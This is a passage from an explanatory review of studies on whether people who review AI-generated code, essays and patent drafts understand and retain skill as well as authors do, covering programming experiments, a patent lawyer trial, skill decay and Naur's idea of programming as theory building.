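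Participants read the task description and said they were ready to start before they learned whether they could use the model. The researchers had told them the study was about code quality and efficiency, so they didn't know a test of understanding would follow. Once their code had passed automatic tests, the experimenter planted four changes in each program, such as a plus sign turned into a minus or a number off by one. For the task they had only read about, participants received a finished program they had never seen, with five changes. They then searched all three programs for the changes without outside help.

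| Code | Changes found | Time spent searching | Seconds per change found (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 |
| Produced with the model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 |

Participants were 20% faster with their own code than with the code they had generated with the model, and found 11% more of the changes. The researchers tested for statistical significance only on the seconds per change found, which combine speed and success, after adjusting for differences such as the task and the person's programming ability. On that measure, participants were 22% faster with their own code than with generated code. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because a gap at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time if there were no real difference (*p* = 0.043). They were 52% faster with generated code than with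 unseen code, and chance is very unlikely to explain that (*p* < 0.001).

People who had used the model were therefore much closer to authors than to strangers. They had written prompts, fitted the answers into the program and corrected it until it passed the tests, which took more than 14 minutes on average. A reviewer who opens a finished draft has much less contact with it. The experiment did not test such reviewers, because participants saw the unfamiliar code for the first time during the search. Someone who had read and approved that code beforehand would presumably have done better than a stranger, but perhaps not as well as someone who had worked on it with the model.

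Part of the author's advantage was memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the changes in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the generated code. A person can remember that a line contained a plus sign without knowing why, so the test may overstate the gap in understanding. But it probably doesn't measure memory alone, because participants who had rated their understanding of the code higher also found changes faster. Five participants thought their own mistakes had helped them by showing them where the task could go wrong, and a reviewer who receives a correct draft doesn't make those mistakes.

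The model still saved participants far more time than they lost searching its code. They took almost 25 minutes to write the code alone, about ten minutes longer than with the model, while searching the generated code took only 30 seconds longer. A programmer would have to return to the code about 20 times to lose the time saved. This estimate excludes the effects of the changes people missed, and each task involved writing only a single function. In a large system, a programmer might need the extra time on every visit to many different parts.

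How people used the model seems to have mattered. In an unplanned analysis, Oertel and colleagues measured how much of the final code participants copied from the model and how much of their prompts they copied from the task description. People who did more of either took longer to find the changes, and those who did both were especially slow. The researchers see this as a sign that heavy reliance and low engagement reduce understanding. But weaker programmers may copy more, and the experiment didn't assign people to rely on the model heavily or lightly.

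Participants didn't spend the time they saved on extra checking. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how they tested the two programs, and ten people said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One of them said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Before the search, 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings thought they understood both programs equally well, while 12 thought they understood their own code better.

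### When an agent edits the code

An AI agent can take over more of the work than a chatbot can, because it edits files itself. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code and showed them each change to accept or reject. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic examples of up to five lines, so they had to write the program or adapt the examples themselves.

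The students then answered 12 questions about their own code while seeing only short extracts of it. Some questions asked which functions the code contained, or which of two equivalent extracts came from it. Others asked what an extract was for, or what would happen if it were changed. Every student had a different program, so a language model wrote much of each quiz to fit the student's code, and the researchers checked the questions it wrote.

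The agent users built a more complete game in less time than the chatbot users but scored much lower on the questions. The difference in scores was more than 0.80 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user understood their code better than at least 79% of the agent users did. The gap remained when the researchers took into account how complete each student's game was, so starting with better code didn't explain it.

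The gap appeared in three of the four kinds of question, but not in those about what would happen if the code changed. This is surprising if reviewers mainly lose track of how and why a program works. Each student answered at most three of those questions, though, so the quiz could easily have missed a difference.

Next, the students had 20 minutes to extend their game without the agent. They had to let players win by taking all four corners, color the symbols, and add a reset button. Both groups did about equally well, which Balepur and colleagues attribute to the agent's users starting with better code but knowing it less well. When the researchers adjusted for how complete the first version had been, the chatbot group did better. Good code can apparently make up for some lack of familiarity with it, at least for small additions. One agent user found that the comments in the code showed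 where to add new features, but that "having not fully reviewed the code made it much harder to understand everything".

A teacher or manager who looked only at the finished games could not have told which agent users understood their games better. Agent users who had scored lower on an earlier web programming quiz built games as complete as those of higher scorers, but understood their own games less. Among chatbot users, higher scorers built more complete games.

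Students who reviewed the agent's work more closely seem to have understood it better. The six students who sometimes accepted changes automatically, by typing their next request without approving the last edit, answered an average of 62% of the questions correctly. The seven who sometimes approved changes one file at a time averaged 78%. The comparison was exploratory, and the groups were very small and could overlap. The students who approved changes file by file had also scored higher on the quiz beforehand, and approving a file doesn't prove that a student read it.

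Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average. This is the experiment's closest test of whether careful review can replace writing, and the result isn't encouraging. But every student in the chatbot group had spent the session putting the program together, while no one had asked the agent's users to study the code it wrote. No group worked without AI, so the experiment also can't show how well an unaided author would have known the code.

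The agent's users knew they understood less, but they still preferred the agent to the chatbot, mainly because it was quick and easy to use.

### Why did two smaller studies find no clear gap?

Two other experiments found that AI made little difference to understanding. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar sports website with about 3,800 lines of code. Each student added one feature without AI, then another with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. After each half-hour session, the students answered questions about the website's code, such as which files they would need to change to add a new error message.

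With Copilot, the students passed an average of 7.2 out of 13 automatic tests, up from 4.2. Their comprehension scores went from 7.9 to 7.3 out of 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer, and scored 5 out of 15 for comprehension.

All of the students used Copilot second, when they already knew the website from the first session. That familiarity could have been expected to raise their scores, so Copilot might have reduced their understanding even though the scores stayed flat. But the students may have learned most of what they were going to learn in the first half hour, in which case flat scores would not suggest a loss. Because no one used Copilot first, the results can't separate these explanations.

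Qiao and colleagues also compared students with higher and lower comprehension scores. While using Copilot, the higher-scoring students went from writing or inserting code back to looking at the code an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the lower-scoring students. The lower-scoring students spent 24% of their time looking at Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the higher-scoring students. Checking the code may have improved their understanding, but students who understood the code better may also have known what to check.

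In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), 21 students added user registration to a web shop with more than 200 files. The researchers randomly assigned 11 of them to use ChatGPT, while the other 10 could only search the web. Afterward, everyone sketched how the parts of the system fit together and answered multiple-choice questions. The average score was 0.59 out of 1 with AI and 0.62 without it.

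That is not a major difference, but the groups were too small to rule out a large loss of understanding. With ten or eleven people in each, an experiment would miss a gap of 0.80 standard deviations more than half the time.

Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the averages hide differences between people. They sorted the students into three types according to how much they depended on AI to understand, plan and carry out the work. The eight "AI-steered" students averaged 0.36 for comprehension, about half the others' average. But the researchers had sorted the students partly by the quality of their sketches, and part of the gap comes from that. Three of the eight also had no access to AI during the task, so their low scores can't result from using it that day, though they might reflect weaker skills or long-standing habits.

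The tests may also have measured different kinds of knowledge. Balepur and colleagues asked about code that the agent had just written. The quizzes in the two smaller studies were mostly about the surrounding system, which students had to explore to some extent whether or not they used AI. Since the generation effect can be limited to what people produce themselves, programmers might learn less about the parts that AI writes but just as much about the rest. None of the experiments tested this directly.

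### Remembering text written with AI

For prose, researchers have mostly tested memory, which is easier to score than understanding. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 adults in Britain and the United States to suggest solutions to eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, participants listed five ideas in a few words each, then expanded each idea into a sentence. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so they expanded some of the chatbot's ideas themselves and had the chatbot expand some of their own.

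About a week later, the participants looked at their 40 sentences mixed with 20 from elsewhere. They recognized about 98% of the sentences they had produced entirely by themselves, compared with 88% when the chatbot had helped with both the idea and the sentence. When the chatbot had supplied only the idea, they recognized 97%. Writing the sentence therefore seems to have mattered more than having the idea, though the test may have favored this result by showing people the sentences and not the ideas.

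Participants found it much harder to remember where an idea had come from. When they had written a sentence about one of the chatbot's ideas, they named the right source 38% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. They mostly claimed the chatbot's ideas as their own. They also overestimated how well they had done.

This doesn't show that they understood the ideas any less. A person can forget who suggested a deposit on plastic bottles and still explain how it would work. But someone who has to defend a document needs to know which judgments they made and which they only accepted. A doctor who rewords the diagnosis in an AI draft might later remember reaching it themselves and be more confident in it than the evidence warrants.

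*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on AI and writing. It uses the phrase "cognitive debt" for the mental cost of relying on AI. Software researchers now use the phrase for the gap between how well a person or team understands a system and how well their work requires them to understand it. In three sessions, 54 people, most of them students at universities around Boston, wrote short essays. Eighteen could use only ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as a source of information, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools.

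The participants wore electrodes that recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG). The researchers measured connectivity, which is how closely the signals from different places on the scalp are related. It was strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in ChatGPT users, who also felt the least ownership of their essays. According to PPC Land's *Study reveals concerning cognitive effects of using ChatGPT for essay writing*, 83% of the ChatGPT users failed to quote accurately from an essay they had finished minutes earlier, compared with 11% in each of the other groups.

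Eighteen of the participants returned for a fourth session and switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and their brain connectivity was lower in some frequency bands. The researchers interpreted this as under-engagement and warned of possible long-term effects on learning.

In *Comment on*, a critique of the experiment, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue that these conclusions go too far. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The brain analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, and the original paper doesn't make clear how the researchers chose them or corrected for chance findings. Weaker connectivity could also reflect a different strategy, a shift in attention or lower motivation rather than less thinking.

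The fourth session is especially hard to interpret. Participants wrote about topics they had met before, so familiarity could explain some of the changes. The paper also contradicts itself about this session. According to the results section, people who switched from ChatGPT to writing alone quoted more accurately than people who switched the other way, but according to the discussion, they quoted less accurately.

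In one group, 15 of 18 people failed to quote a sentence from their essays, compared with two of 18 in each of the others. But Stanković and colleagues doubt that quoting a sentence shows whether someone understands an essay. For example, an AI may write longer sentences, which are harder to repeat exactly. The researchers who ran the study also asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but did not report the results.

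People who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as those who had no tools, so using an outside aid didn't by itself harm their memory. They still had to compose the essay. Neon Vagabond's *Seriously?*, a critical blog post, points out that participants most often asked ChatGPT to write the essay (97 requests, against 43 for guidance or clarification). The experiment may therefore show mainly that people remember little of the wording of an essay they didn't write. That is relevant to review, but it doesn't show how much participants would have known if they had checked the essay line by line.

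### What about an expert who reviews carefully?

Most participants in the programming and essay experiments were students, and their tasks took a few hours at most. An experienced programmer reading a familiar kind of code might learn more from it than a student does. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students with more background knowledge understood their code better in both groups. But expertise may not close the gap in understanding between reviewers and authors, since it would also help experts understand code they had written themselves.

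Even less is known about careful review. None of these experiments compared authors with experts who were given a finished draft and told to check it thoroughly. Oertel et al. and Balepur et al. also did not tell participants that their understanding would be tested, so that nobody would study the code more than usual. That was sensible for measuring ordinary habits, but a professional who signs a document knows that someone may ask about it. Reviewers who expect questions might take more time and close much of the gap, as people who expected a memory test did in Grinschgl's copying experiment.

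The models were also weaker than current ones. When the researchers gave the model in Oertel's experiment only the task description, it failed the grading task in all ten trial runs. Participants who used it had to find out what was wrong, and probably learned something about the code by doing so. With a model that got the task right immediately, they might have known the code little better than a stranger would. But Oertel and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could also make the code easier to understand, because it might write code closer to what the programmer expects.

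None of these studies tested doctors or lawyers on documents they had reviewed. The programming results may not carry over to doctors, who have also met the patient. These results may apply better to a lawyer who reviews an AI-drafted contract for a deal that colleagues negotiated, since the draft may be most of what the lawyer sees of the deal.

A direct test in medicine would be fairly simple. Doctors could watch the same recorded consultation, then some would write the note, some would review an AI draft, and some would review the draft knowing that a colleague would call with questions. Two days later, researchers could ask everyone what the patient believed, what remained uncertain and why they had chosen the treatment. The doctors would have to answer without the note, because otherwise the test would measure how well they read it. Comparing the two groups of reviewers would show how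 much of any gap between writers and reviewers comes from not writing and how much from not expecting to need the information.

It isn't clear how to prevent this loss of understanding, even in programming. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted software development, notes that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

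## Do experts keep their skill when AI does the drafting?

A lawyer who remembers little about the contract they approved this morning may still be able to write a good one without AI tomorrow. People gain and lose that skill over months or years, but most experiments with AI last an afternoon. In one recent exception, patent lawyers used an AI drafting tool for three months and then took a test without it.

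### The patent experiment

A patent application describes an invention and contains claims, the sentences that define what the patent will protect. A single word can change how much protection the inventor gets, so lawyers usually practice for years under senior colleagues before they write claims well.

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. According to a detailed Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), the researchers invited 24 firms that regularly did patent work for Google. The 11 that accepted recommended 156 lawyers, of whom 133 completed the introduction. The researchers randomly gave 90 of them an AI tool, while the other 43 kept their usual legal software and got the tool when the study ended. To keep the two groups similar, the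 researchers randomized separately within each firm, and separately for more and less experienced lawyers.

The tool, InFlow, was an unreleased Google product that could rewrite a passage, insert new text, comment on a draft as an editor or an expert might, and look for inconsistencies. The lawyers could use it in many ways besides checking text it had written, so the study isn't a pure test of reviewing in place of writing.

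After about ten days and again after about 90, the lawyers wrote part of a patent application for an imaginary invention, using the inventor's notes and drawings. Only the AI group could use the tool. At day 90, everyone also corrected a flawed patent draft without AI. They marked changes to its claims and sections such as the background and summary, and added five to ten comments on its strengths and weaknesses. Patent lawyers do similar work when they check each other's drafts for "patent profanity", words such as "must" and "essential" that narrow the protection unnecessarily.

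Six attorneys from a separate firm graded the work, two for each submission, without knowing who had used AI. They rated each submission from one to five on enforceability, technical accuracy, completeness, clarity and "strategic ambiguity", which means keeping the claims as broad and flexible as the patent office allows.

In *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that the AI group's drafts scored 0.34 standard deviations higher at day 10 and 0.38 higher at day 90. The day 10 gain is equivalent to moving up about ten places in a ranking of 100 lawyers. According to Park, juniors (lawyers with less than seven years of experience) improved their drafts more than seniors did.

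The result was different on the test without AI, where seniors who had used the tool for three months scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who hadn't. Juniors showed no average gain, and Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that their scores split, with more strong scores and more low ones. *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Autor calling AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". Autor's explanation is that only people who already understood the work could build on it.

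"Gain" here means a lead over the lawyers without AI, because nobody took the correction test at the start. The original plan, which Autor (2025) registered as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, was to give the test in both rounds. Without a starting score, the experiment can't show whether any lawyer's skill rose or fell. It also provides no evidence that the juniors lost skill, since those with AI did about as well on average as those without it.

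### Did the lawyers get better at writing or at reviewing?

The final test measured how well lawyers correct a draft. Nobody in the AI group had to write one alone, so the seniors could have become better at spotting bad claims but slower at writing their own. The result for seniors is good news for a firm that plans to have AI write its drafts, because reviewing may be the more important skill there. It is less reassuring for a firm that has to keep working when the software is down.

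The test may also have favored people who were used to AI text, because the researchers generated the flawed draft with AI. A lawyer who had spent three months reading such text might know its typical weaknesses. That knowledge is useful for reviewing AI drafts, but it might help less with a draft from a human colleague.

Using the tool for three months may also have been good practice for the test. Each time the AI suggests a claim, the lawyer must decide whether it is too narrow, too broad or wrong. Seniors can usually tell, so each suggestion gives them an exercise whose answer they can check. A junior who can't tell may accept a bad suggestion and learn the wrong lesson, while a more careful junior might look up the rule and learn a lot. This would explain both the seniors' lead and the wider spread among juniors, but the experiment didn't test it.

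### How reliable is the difference between seniors and juniors?

Of the 133 lawyers, 42 did not complete the final test. Completion rates were similar, at 69% in the AI group and 67% in the other group, but the people who dropped out of each group could still have differed. For example, if juniors who struggled without the tool were more likely to skip the test, the scores of the remaining juniors would overstate the skill of juniors as a whole.

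Only 24 juniors took the test, and just seven of them were in the group without AI. A rough calculation shows how little such small numbers can settle. If scores vary by one standard deviation in each group, the margin of error for the difference between 17 people and seven is

1.96 × √(1/17 + 1/7) ≈ 0.9

standard deviations in either direction. An average difference near zero is therefore compatible with juniors having gained more than the seniors did, or having fallen far behind. The wider spread is uncertain too, because one or two unusual people can change the spread of a group of seven.

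The same calculation for the seniors (45 with AI and 22 without) gives a margin of error of about 0.5, slightly more than their lead of 0.45. A statistical model that adjusts for differences between firms or graders can be more precise, but the senior result also needs to be replicated. The margin of error for the difference between the junior and senior results is about one standard deviation. Autor's claim that AI widens the gap in skill depends on that difference, so it is less certain than the finding that AI improved the drafts.

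The graders often disagreed. The correlation between two graders' scores was between 0.47 and 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If the final score is the average of two graders' scores, about a quarter to a third of the variation in final scores comes from grader disagreement rather than the quality of the work. The graders didn't know who had used AI, so their disagreement shouldn't favor either group, but it makes real differences harder to detect.

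Google built the tool, paid for the study, and employs Autor's six co-authors. Autor is a visiting fellow there, and the firms do business with Google. The public plan and outside graders reduce the risk of bias, and the result for juniors would hardly help Google promote the tool. Still, a different tool might have had different effects.

### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied the early stage of learning a skill. They recruited 52 software developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half of them could use a chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution if asked.

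Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The developers who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap (*p* = 0.01). The AI users had finished the earlier task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. According to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship program supported the research, the quiz gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a large part of a reviewer's job.

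The researchers suspect that developers learned the most from errors. Those without AI ran into more errors and had to work out the cause, and many of those errors involved the concepts that the quiz tested.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How the developers used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
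| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

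The people in the top row worked much like careful reviewers. They accepted code they hadn't written, then questioned the AI until they understood it. They had the highest score in the table, but there were only two of them. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out, random assignment allows a causal conclusion about the average effect of AI, but not about these patterns of use. The developers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious or capable ones may have chosen differently.

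More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, the same threshold that made a patent lawyer senior. Their experience was in programming generally, and Trio was new to all of them. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes using an existing skill from forming a new one, and notes that the same professional can be in either position depending on the subject. For example, a senior patent lawyer who moves from engines to gene editing may be partly a junior again in the new field.

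### When practice with AI teaches more

Other experiments have found that people learn more with AI. Lira (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, reports one in which 2,238 people learned to write better cover letters. After a short lesson on five principles, such as making a letter easy to read, some people practiced by rewriting a poor letter alone. Others practiced with an AI tool that instantly rewrote the letter for them, and a third group didn't practice. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI.

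People who had practiced with AI wrote better letters than people who had practiced alone, by 0.38 standard deviations. The difference was about as large (0.41) in another test a day later. The AI group had also worked less during practice, pressing about a quarter as many keys. Still, 95% made at least one change to the AI's version.

A later experiment with 2,003 people included a group who could read an AI-written letter but not edit it. This group did as well on the test as people who had practiced with the tool. This looks like the worked example effect.

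The size of the benefit depends on who judges the letters. The main scores came from GPT-4o, which rated how well each letter followed the same five principles the practice tool had used to rewrite letters. Human raters mostly agreed with those scores. But the advantage was small, though probably real, when other people saw two letters and picked the one more likely to win an interview. They chose letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters from people who had practiced alone 50% of the time.

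Practicing alone was also a weak baseline. It took about four minutes, with no feedback, and a day later the people who had done it wrote no better than those who hadn't practiced at all. A junior lawyer, by contrast, spends months drafting under a supervisor who corrects each draft. Lira did compare the tool with human feedback in another experiment. Practice with AI led to slightly higher scores (0.20 standard deviations) than comments from professional editors, but human judges were equally likely to pick letters from either group for an interview.

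In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 210 Middlebury College undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Some could use ChatGPT or other AI tools, while the rest could use only ordinary sources. On a five-question test taken without AI immediately afterward, the students who had been allowed AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher, a difference of 6.3 percentage points, or about a third of a question. They were still 0.27 standard deviations ahead on a longer test a week later.

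These students spent 10% less time drafting than the others, and more time reading and looking things up. They still wrote most of their essays themselves, so this need not contradict the idea that people learn by writing. Only 16% of those allowed AI used it to draft text, while 44% used it to explain difficult concepts. According to Fan, the students who had AI generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use AI, though they too had chosen how to use it.

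Students who had been allowed AI while learning broke the rules more often during the later test, so some of their lead may come from cheating.

### Why do the experiments disagree?

A finished cover letter shows most of what a beginner needs to learn, because they can see and copy qualities such as being short and easy to scan. But a working program doesn't show the errors its author had to understand to write it. Patent claims are probably similar, because a reader can't see which broader wordings the lawyer rejected, or why. Copying good examples may therefore improve a junior's style much sooner than their judgment.

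The participants also had different reasons to learn. Each correct answer gave the Middlebury students another lottery ticket for a $100 prize. Shen and Tamkin told their developers to expect a quiz but asked them to work as fast as possible. Half of the AI users whose methods they classified relied on the assistant to do much of the coding or fix the errors. An associate at a busy law firm, with a deadline and no quiz, is probably in a situation more like the developers'.

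The experiments also tested different things. Students answered questions about a topic, developers found errors in code, job seekers rewrote letters, and lawyers corrected a patent draft. After using the same tool, someone could do better on one kind of test and worse on another.

Fan's review of other experiments found effects on unaided performance ranging from clearly harmful to clearly helpful. In trials with 1,222 people in total, AI assistance reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In another experiment, people who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than people who had studied without one. The logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a smaller difference in the same direction. People who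 had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked, though weaker players may have asked more often.

Fan concludes that the results seem to depend on how much of the thinking people do themselves, but that this is unproven. Researchers can't randomly assign how hard people think while using an assistant, only whether they get one.

### Can experienced people lose a skill?

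In most of these experiments, people learned something new over a few days at most, so the results reveal little about whether experts forget how to do familiar work. Contractor and Reyes cite a more relevant study from medicine, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), of colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had started using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The experienced doctors there still did some procedures without it. In procedures without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centers introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of about a fifth.

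This was a before-and-after comparison, so AI may not be the cause. The patients could have differed between the two periods, or the doctors could have been busier. Once AI was available, the doctors may also have used it more for some kinds of patients than others. Searching a moving image is very different from reading a document.

The doctors seemed to get worse over a few months, while the senior lawyers seemed to get better. One possible reason is that the researchers judged the doctors on noticing growths, a task that AI had partly taken over. The lawyers still had to assess the text their tool produced, and they also had to assess text in the final test. If this is right, a test of writing a patent without AI might show senior lawyers getting worse. But the two studies differ in so many ways that this is only a guess.

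Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) studied a much longer case, at an accounting firm where software had for years tracked the value of fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, as they aged. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found that they no longer knew how to do this work themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was running.

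This evidence comes from one firm, and the researchers relied largely on what people there told them, with no test scores from earlier years. The software did the accountants' routine calculations for them, whereas a lawyer reading an AI draft still sees every sentence. The accountants are most comparable to a reviewer who approves drafts without reading them carefully. Still, the case shows how a firm can miss a loss of skill for years if nobody has to work without the software.

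### Losing a skill and never learning it

An accountant who has forgotten a procedure may still recognize a wrong result or relearn the steps quickly, and a firm can slow the loss by having experienced people do some of the work without AI. A trainee who never learned the procedure has no earlier knowledge to draw on, and colleagues may not notice the gap because AI can make the trainee's work look like an expert's. In the patent experiment, the juniors' drafts improved most, but the juniors showed no average gain in the test without AI, which a partner who judged them by their drafts would not have seen.

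In the interview study *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most of the junior developers felt they learned less deeply with AI than through reading, research, and trial and error. Some said the effort of finding an answer had been part of how they learned. These are impressions, and the researchers didn't test what the developers knew.

The patent experiment can't show whether juniors who use AI will become good reviewers. It lasted three months, less than 4% of the seven years that separate a junior from a senior. Juniors without AI probably didn't improve much in that time, so juniors with AI had little opportunity to fall behind. A small difference in how much people learn each month could take years to show up in a test.

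### Who will review the drafts in ten years?

Having seniors review what AI and juniors produce may work well for a firm for some time. But some of those seniors will retire over the next ten years, and the juniors who stay will replace them. The lawyers whose skill seemed to improve with AI had mostly learned to draft before they had it. Someone who joins now may spend their first seven years approving AI-drafted patents instead of writing their own, as earlier lawyers did.

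*How AI Changes the Apprenticeship Path*, a patent law firm's page aimed partly at recruits, warns that such a lawyer could end up "senior in title and junior in instinct". The firm has a reason to stress the danger, since the page also describes software for training juniors. But Bainbridge had the same worry about the control room operators who would succeed the first generation.

Economists have begun to model this problem. Fan cites several papers in which automating entry-level work removes the tasks from which juniors used to learn what experts know. A firm may have little reason to prevent this on its own, because if it pays juniors to write drafts slowly by hand, a competitor may hire them once they are good.

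If the wider spread among juniors is real, the outlook is less bleak than their average suggests. Suppose a firm's reviewers need to score 70 on a test of reviewing, and its ten juniors all score 60. None of them qualifies. If AI raises five of them to 80 and lowers the other five to 40, the average is still 60, but five now qualify. The firm then has to identify those five. It can do so by testing all ten without AI, but perhaps not by looking at their AI-assisted drafts.

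Future reviewers might also need less skill because the drafts will be better. That would help with routine applications, but the few remaining errors could be harder to spot, and someone would still be responsible for them. According to Nordqvist, the US Patent and Trademark Office's 2024 guidance leaves lawyers responsible for checking the accuracy of the filings they submit, whether or not they used AI.

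A lawyer who started practicing in 2025 and has always drafted with AI will not count as a senior until 2032. Nobody can repeat the patent experiment with seniors who trained this way until there are many of them.

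## What happens to the knowledge a group shares?

When a senior patent lawyer retires, the firm loses the lawyer's skill and what they knew about particular patents, such as why a claim says "fastener" when the inventor's notes said "screw". Colleagues can still read the file, but the reason may not be in it. Programmers often run into this problem because they spend much of their time changing code other people wrote.

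### Naur's argument

The classic account is *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), in which the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers' main product is their own understanding of how a program deals with some part of the world. He considered the code and its documentation secondary.

Naur called this understanding a theory, in a sense taken from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, defend it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the real world and why the part was written that way. When the world changes, they can see how to change the program without spoiling its design.

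Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One group had written it, and another wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simple structure. The first group saw the problem instantly and suggested easy solutions within the existing design. Later, other programmers took over the extended compiler without any such advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

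The documents had discussed the features that the second group overlooked, but the group failed to recognize that the old design could already handle the new problem. Naur thought that nobody can write down rules for seeing such similarities between new problems and existing designs, just as nobody can for recognizing a face or a tune. New programmers therefore have to work alongside people who already have the theory. Naur considered a program dead once the team that had its theory broke up, even if the program still ran.

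Naur called it "strictly impossible" to recover a program's theory from documents alone. That seems too strong, since programmers do learn to maintain old systems after the original programmers have left. Naur allows that a new team might build its own theory, at a high cost, and that this theory might not match the program. Naur also relied on only a couple of cases he had seen or heard about.

For other expert documents, the argument probably matters most when someone will have to change or defend the work later. A patent examiner may object to a claim two years after a lawyer wrote it, and whoever replies has to know which words the client can safely give up. The argument matters less for a sprained ankle's discharge note, which nobody is likely to revise. A doctor who takes over a case can also question and examine the patient, while a programmer who runs an inherited program won't learn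 from it why the original programmers rejected a simpler design.

### Three kinds of debt

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) applies Naur's idea to teams that use AI. Programmers have long used "technical debt" for shortcuts that make code harder to change later. Storey uses "cognitive debt" for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system, and adds "intent debt" for goals, limits and reasons that nobody recorded. A team may never recover those reasons, even though it can still repair messy code years later.

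Storey defines cognitive debt for teams because no one person understands all of a large system. The team therefore needs at least one person who understands each part. Suppose four programmers each understand a random half of a system. The chance that none of them understands a given part is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. If each understands only a random quarter, the chance is (3/4)⁴, or about 32%. Halving each person's knowledge makes the portion that nobody understands about five times as large. A team that gave each person a different quarter would have no such gap, but it would lose a quarter of its knowledge whenever someone left.

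Storey noticed the problem in a student team building a product with AI. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. This is one anecdote, and student teams got stuck before AI too.

### How one feature can go wrong

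An invented example shows where each debt arises. A group of clinics wants its booking system to text patients the day before an appointment. A programmer discusses this with an AI agent and mentions that the counseling clinic should be left out because some of its patients share a phone with their families. The agent writes the feature, including a line that skips clinic 14, the counseling clinic. It also writes code to format phone numbers, which the system already had. The duplicate code is technical debt, because anyone who changes the format now has to change it in two places.

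A colleague reviews the pull request. The code is tidy, the tests pass, and the description mentions reminders for "eligible patients". The colleague approves it without asking about clinic 14. The reason the code skips that clinic exists only in a chat that the programmer closes that afternoon, so the team now has intent debt. The programmer still remembers the reason and could explain it, so the cognitive debt appears only three months later, when the programmer takes another job.

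Seven months after the approval, the counseling clinic complains that its patients keep missing appointments. A new programmer finds the line and asks an AI model about it. The model suggests that clinic 14 was probably a test site. The programmer deletes the line, the tests pass again, and that evening a teenager's parents read a text about a counseling session. A one-sentence comment in the code, or a colleague who remembered the reason for the line, would have prevented this, but removing the duplicate phone code would not have.

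### What programmers report

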